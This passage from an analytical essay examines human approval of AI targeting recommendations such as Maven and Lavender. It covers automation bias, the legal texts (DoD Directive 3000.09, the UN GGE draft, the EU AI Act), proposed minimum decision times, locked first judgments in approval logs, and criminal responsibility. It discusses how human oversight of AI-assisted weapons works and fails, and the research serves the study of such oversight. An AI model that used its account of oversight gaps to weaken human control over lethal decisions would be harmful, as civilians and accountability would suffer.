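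In missile defence, even 30 seconds may be too long. A missile travelling at one kilometre per second reaches a ship 60 kilometres away in a minute. Summers notes that automated air defences already complete engagements without a person, but only within narrow limits that people set beforehand. People therefore have to make their judgment earlier, when officers decide which speeds, heights and directions the system may treat as a missile, and which air corridors it must leave alone. Officers can use the slower designs for that decision, including a dissenter who looks for airliners that would meet those criteria.

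During the engagement, a person can still watch for a reason to stop. Participants in the West Point experiment had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft, so a quick judgment is possible when the question is simple and the evidence is a single picture. The crew of the USS Vincennes overrode a correct identification of an airliner, which suggests a rule that favors holding fire. If the system identifies an aircraft as civilian, it could block the shot until a second person, working from different evidence, agrees to the override.

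## Rules, records and blame

Having an approver judge a target before seeing the machine's recommendation takes staff and time, and no published rule seems to require it. The main legal and policy texts on AI in targeting call for human judgment in general terms, and some call on states to reduce automation bias, but none requires this step. Armed forces keep most of their rules of engagement and unit procedures secret, so some commands may have such a rule.

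### What the texts require

The laws of war already require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, such as checking that a truck is a rocket launcher. They don't specify whether a person must do this before or after reading the software's label.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in weapons, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't specify the level or when that judgment must occur. *Hands on the Trigger*, an April 2026 paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats the directive's January 2023 version as current policy and describes it as classifying weapons by whether a person or the system selects the targets. Maven recommends targets and leaves the firing to other systems, so the directive seems barely to apply to the screen where an approver reads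 Maven's recommendations. The Pentagon's civilian-harm plan called for red teams, but much of that work has stopped.

The Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in 2023, asks states to train the people who use these systems or approve their use, partly to reduce automation bias. The declaration is not binding, and training may not be enough, since physicians with AI training still followed wrong advice from AI.

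States have negotiated longest under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines. In December 2025, its group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (the "GGE on LAWS") produced a draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which recommends but does not require that states take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The draft covers only weapons that identify, select and engage targets "without intervention by a human operator", so it leaves out systems in which an approver accepts each target, even though those are the systems where an approver's automation bias causes harm.

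The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to an automatic UN transcript. The wording had changed since the December draft, which called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In another UN transcript, Greece's delegate reluctantly accepts "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the word "human" attached to both nouns. A third UN transcript shows that Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the agreed elements create no new legal obligations. The 128 states involved had not published the text when The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the agreement, and the clause on automation bias may have changed too.

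The convention's Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Governments agreed that the experts should spend two years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the result and pointed out that 163 states had called in a UN committee for negotiations a month earlier. Even a binding protocol in 2028 might not help approvers if it kept the draft's definition.

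The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias in binding law, but this provision, like the Act's two-person rule, does not apply to purely military systems. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable awareness of the bias, and argue that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes. An army that copied the rule might add a warning to the manual but leave the machine's label on the screen.

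### Five seconds and a certificate

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. The law would exempt defensive systems that cannot wait.

The group reports that people understand almost nothing of a scene in under about three seconds, and that the benefit of more time tails off after about seven. One of the two studies it cites tested drivers of automated cars in a laboratory. An approver who has to compare a video, intercepts and a map probably needs much longer. The group also argues that when an engagement takes ten seconds or less, the difference between automatic and manual operation becomes meaningless, because the operator cannot assess a recommendation and override it in time.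 A five-second minimum is well inside that range. The group calls the minimum a precondition for oversight and does not claim that it guarantees oversight.

The proposed law's five-second minimum would change little at a targeting desk. Even the disputed figure of 20 seconds per Lavender target is four times as long. At the pace of the campaign against Iran, with 342 targets a day, the minimum would add up to less than half an hour of work a day across the whole force.

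The group also proposes requiring developers to certify a system before the military awards a contract, by documenting its training data, test conditions, known failures and unsuitable uses. The paper gives the example of Maven's image recognition, which was trained on Middle Eastern imagery and was of little use in Ukraine until its training data included satellite images of that country.

The group argues that design choices largely determine the conditions for oversight before anyone uses a system. This is a good reason to certify the approver's screen as well, though the paper does not propose it. Certification could require developers to show that the software can hide its recommendation and lock the approver's first judgment, and to report how often trained approvers accepted wrong recommendations with each version of the display.

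### What a locked judgment proves

A locked first judgment separates mistakes that an ordinary approval log would record identically.

| Approver's first judgment | Machine | Decision | What the truck was | What investigators learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanker | Launcher | Strike | Tanker | The approver was right and gave way |
| Launcher | Launcher | Strike | Tanker | Both misread the truck, or shared a bad record |
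| Launcher | Tanker | Strike | Tanker | The approver overrode a correct machine |
| Tanker | Launcher | No strike | Launcher | The approver overrode a correct machine |

The first row points to the display, or pressure on the approver, as the thing to fix. The second points to the evidence, and the last two point to the approver's skill or distrust of the software.

Timestamps also matter, because blame can depend on how long the operators had to decide. On 22 March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft that the system had misidentified as an enemy missile, killing both crew members. Drawing on the British accident summary, Coco (2023) writes in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* that the operators had about a minute to decide. Americans for Responsible Innovation says less than ten seconds passed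 between detection and impact. The operators could have questioned the classification if they had a minute, but hardly if they had less than ten seconds.

The same record can mislead a court. In the earlier example with unrelated errors, the approver and the machine disagree on 26 nominations in 100. The machine is right on 18 of them, so an approver who always defers to it will be right in 69% of disagreements. In the other eight cases, the file will show that the approver wrote "tanker" and then approved a strike on a tanker. Investigators mostly open files after a strike has killed civilians, so they will see those eight cases and rarely the 18 in which the approver was right to defer.

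An approver who never changes a first judgment to match the machine's has the opposite problem. In eighteen files, that approver will have rejected a real launcher against the machine's advice, and one of those launchers may later kill soldiers. Only an approver who agreed with the machine from the start has nothing to explain. Approvers who fear being blamed for what is in the log will try to guess the machine's answer, or write "cannot tell" on every file, and the first judgment will lose its value.

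In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) describe how a system's recommendation becomes the default in other institutions when staff must justify at length any departure from it, because the requirement makes disagreeing harder. They cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment software was particularly reliable but preferred to use it because it reduced their own professional risk.

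A command could reduce the problem by requiring the same kind of reason for agreeing as for disagreeing, and by reviewing a random sample of files, including those where nothing went wrong. It could also keep routine reviews separate from discipline, but it cannot promise approvers immunity, because the same log may be the best evidence of a war crime. The UN draft would require states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating possible violations.

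### Criminal responsibility

Coco, a lecturer in law at the University of Essex, asks whether automation bias can clear an operator of a war crime. In one of his scenarios, a drone misidentifies a civilian car as an enemy vehicle and prompts its operator to approve firing, and the operator does.

Under the Statute of the International Criminal Court, prosecutors must usually prove intent and knowledge. An approver who believed the label did not know that the people in the car were civilians, so Coco concludes that the mistake will probably rule out a conviction for attacking civilians. An honest mistake is enough even if it was unreasonable, though judges may doubt that an absurd mistake was honest. For the crime of causing excessive civilian harm, the accused must actually have judged the harm excessive, and an approver who accepted the software's estimate of three civilians probably never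 did.

The value of a locked record as evidence could depend on the legal standard. Suppose the approver wrote "water tanker, 70%", saw the machine's answer, and approved the strike five seconds later without opening anything else. The International Criminal Court has read "knowledge" as something close to certainty, so 70% followed by a change of mind may not be enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a lower standard, recklessness, which covers a person who accepts the possibility of a result without being certain of it. Under that standard, the record would be strong evidence against the approver, who could otherwise claim never to have doubted the machine's label.

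Some national laws could go further and punish negligence, the failure to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Even an approver who recorded "launcher" might then be guilty if the log showed that they never opened the video. But this standard can be hard to apply. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1992 simulator study in which 75% of pilots shut down the wrong engine on the advice of an automated checklist, compared with 25% of those using a traditional one. If three quarters of trained professionals make a mistake, a defense lawyer can argue that a reasonable person would have made it too.

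Coco suggests that lawmakers consider a negligence offence, or one that requires no guilty state of mind, with lower sentences than for intentional crimes. He also suggests making operators explain fully why they accepted a target. He acknowledges that researchers disagree about whether accountability reduces automation bias. Telling people who used Kupfer's dashboard that they would be interviewed later made no clear difference. A negligence offence would give approvers another reason to keep their doubts out of the record.

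### Deference and the duty to judge

Jovchevski and his co-authors, philosophers and engineers at Delft University of Technology, distinguish two moral failures in operators who follow a machine's wrong recommendation. One is negligence, in which the operator never looks at the available evidence. The other is deference, in which the operator sees that the evidence contradicts the machine and follows the machine anyway.

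The Delft researchers argue that decisions to kill should rest on someone's moral judgment, and that the person who makes one must be able to justify it with reasons about the case, such as the tubes on the truck's bed. An approver who defers to the system can only say that it has usually been right. The researchers think that is not enough when lives are at stake, because the human is there to treat the machine's output as open to question. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did this in 1983, when he correctly judged a computer warning of American missiles to be a false alarm.

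The researchers accept that deference can be rational when a machine is much better than people at a task that people cannot check. This exception matters because, as the 69% figure shows, giving way was usually the accurate choice. The researchers also seem to judge deference partly by its results. In Rosbach's experiment, they count the pathologists' 38 changes from right to wrong as bias, but not the 29 from wrong to right, though the pathologists may have reasoned the same way in both cases.

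If a log records why approvers changed their minds, reviewers can judge the decision without relying on its outcome. "Watched 14:06 again, two tubes visible" gives evidence about the truck, while "machine at 91%" shows deference, whatever the truck turns out to be. The researchers also call a fatal error caused by deference morally worse than the same error by a fully autonomous weapon. That is hard to accept as a general claim, particularly if the approver had no real chance to judge.

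### Who sets the pace

Approvers seldom choose how many files they get, how many colleagues are on shift or what the screen shows. The Delft researchers make this point about Lavender, arguing that if operators had no reasonable time to verify the targets, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, not automation bias. Responsibility would then shift toward whoever set the pace of approvals.

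Commanders can be responsible for crimes by their subordinates, but Coco doubts that this applies when the subordinate lacked the required state of mind and so committed no crime. The UN draft states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Palantir has denied responsibility for the data in its system, and the approver may be the only person who signed the file.

A friction step can make this worse. In the earlier queue, one approver gets 60 files an hour, which leaves 60 seconds for each, but a file takes 70 seconds when the approver has to judge it first. The approver has to cut corners on some files, and the log records each cut under the approver's name. If one of those files leads to a wrong strike, the command can point out that its procedure required an independent judgment and that the approver signed for one.

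The second Patriot accident of 2003 shows that the value of a human step depends on the system around it. After the loss of the Tornado, the US Army kept launchers on standby so that someone had to act deliberately before they could fire. A tactical director then ordered the launchers to ready status as a preparation, and the system automatically engaged an aircraft that turned out to be American. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. An inquiry that looked only for the person who gave the order would have identified the director but overlooked the role of the system's design.

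The log should therefore record the approver's conditions along with the judgment, including the number of files waiting, the approvers on shift, any target rate the commander had ordered, the evidence available and the version of the screen. Three seconds on a file means something different when 34 files are waiting than when none are. The proposed waiver could also help, because if a commander had to sign it before approvers could skip the first look, the record would show who decided to save time.
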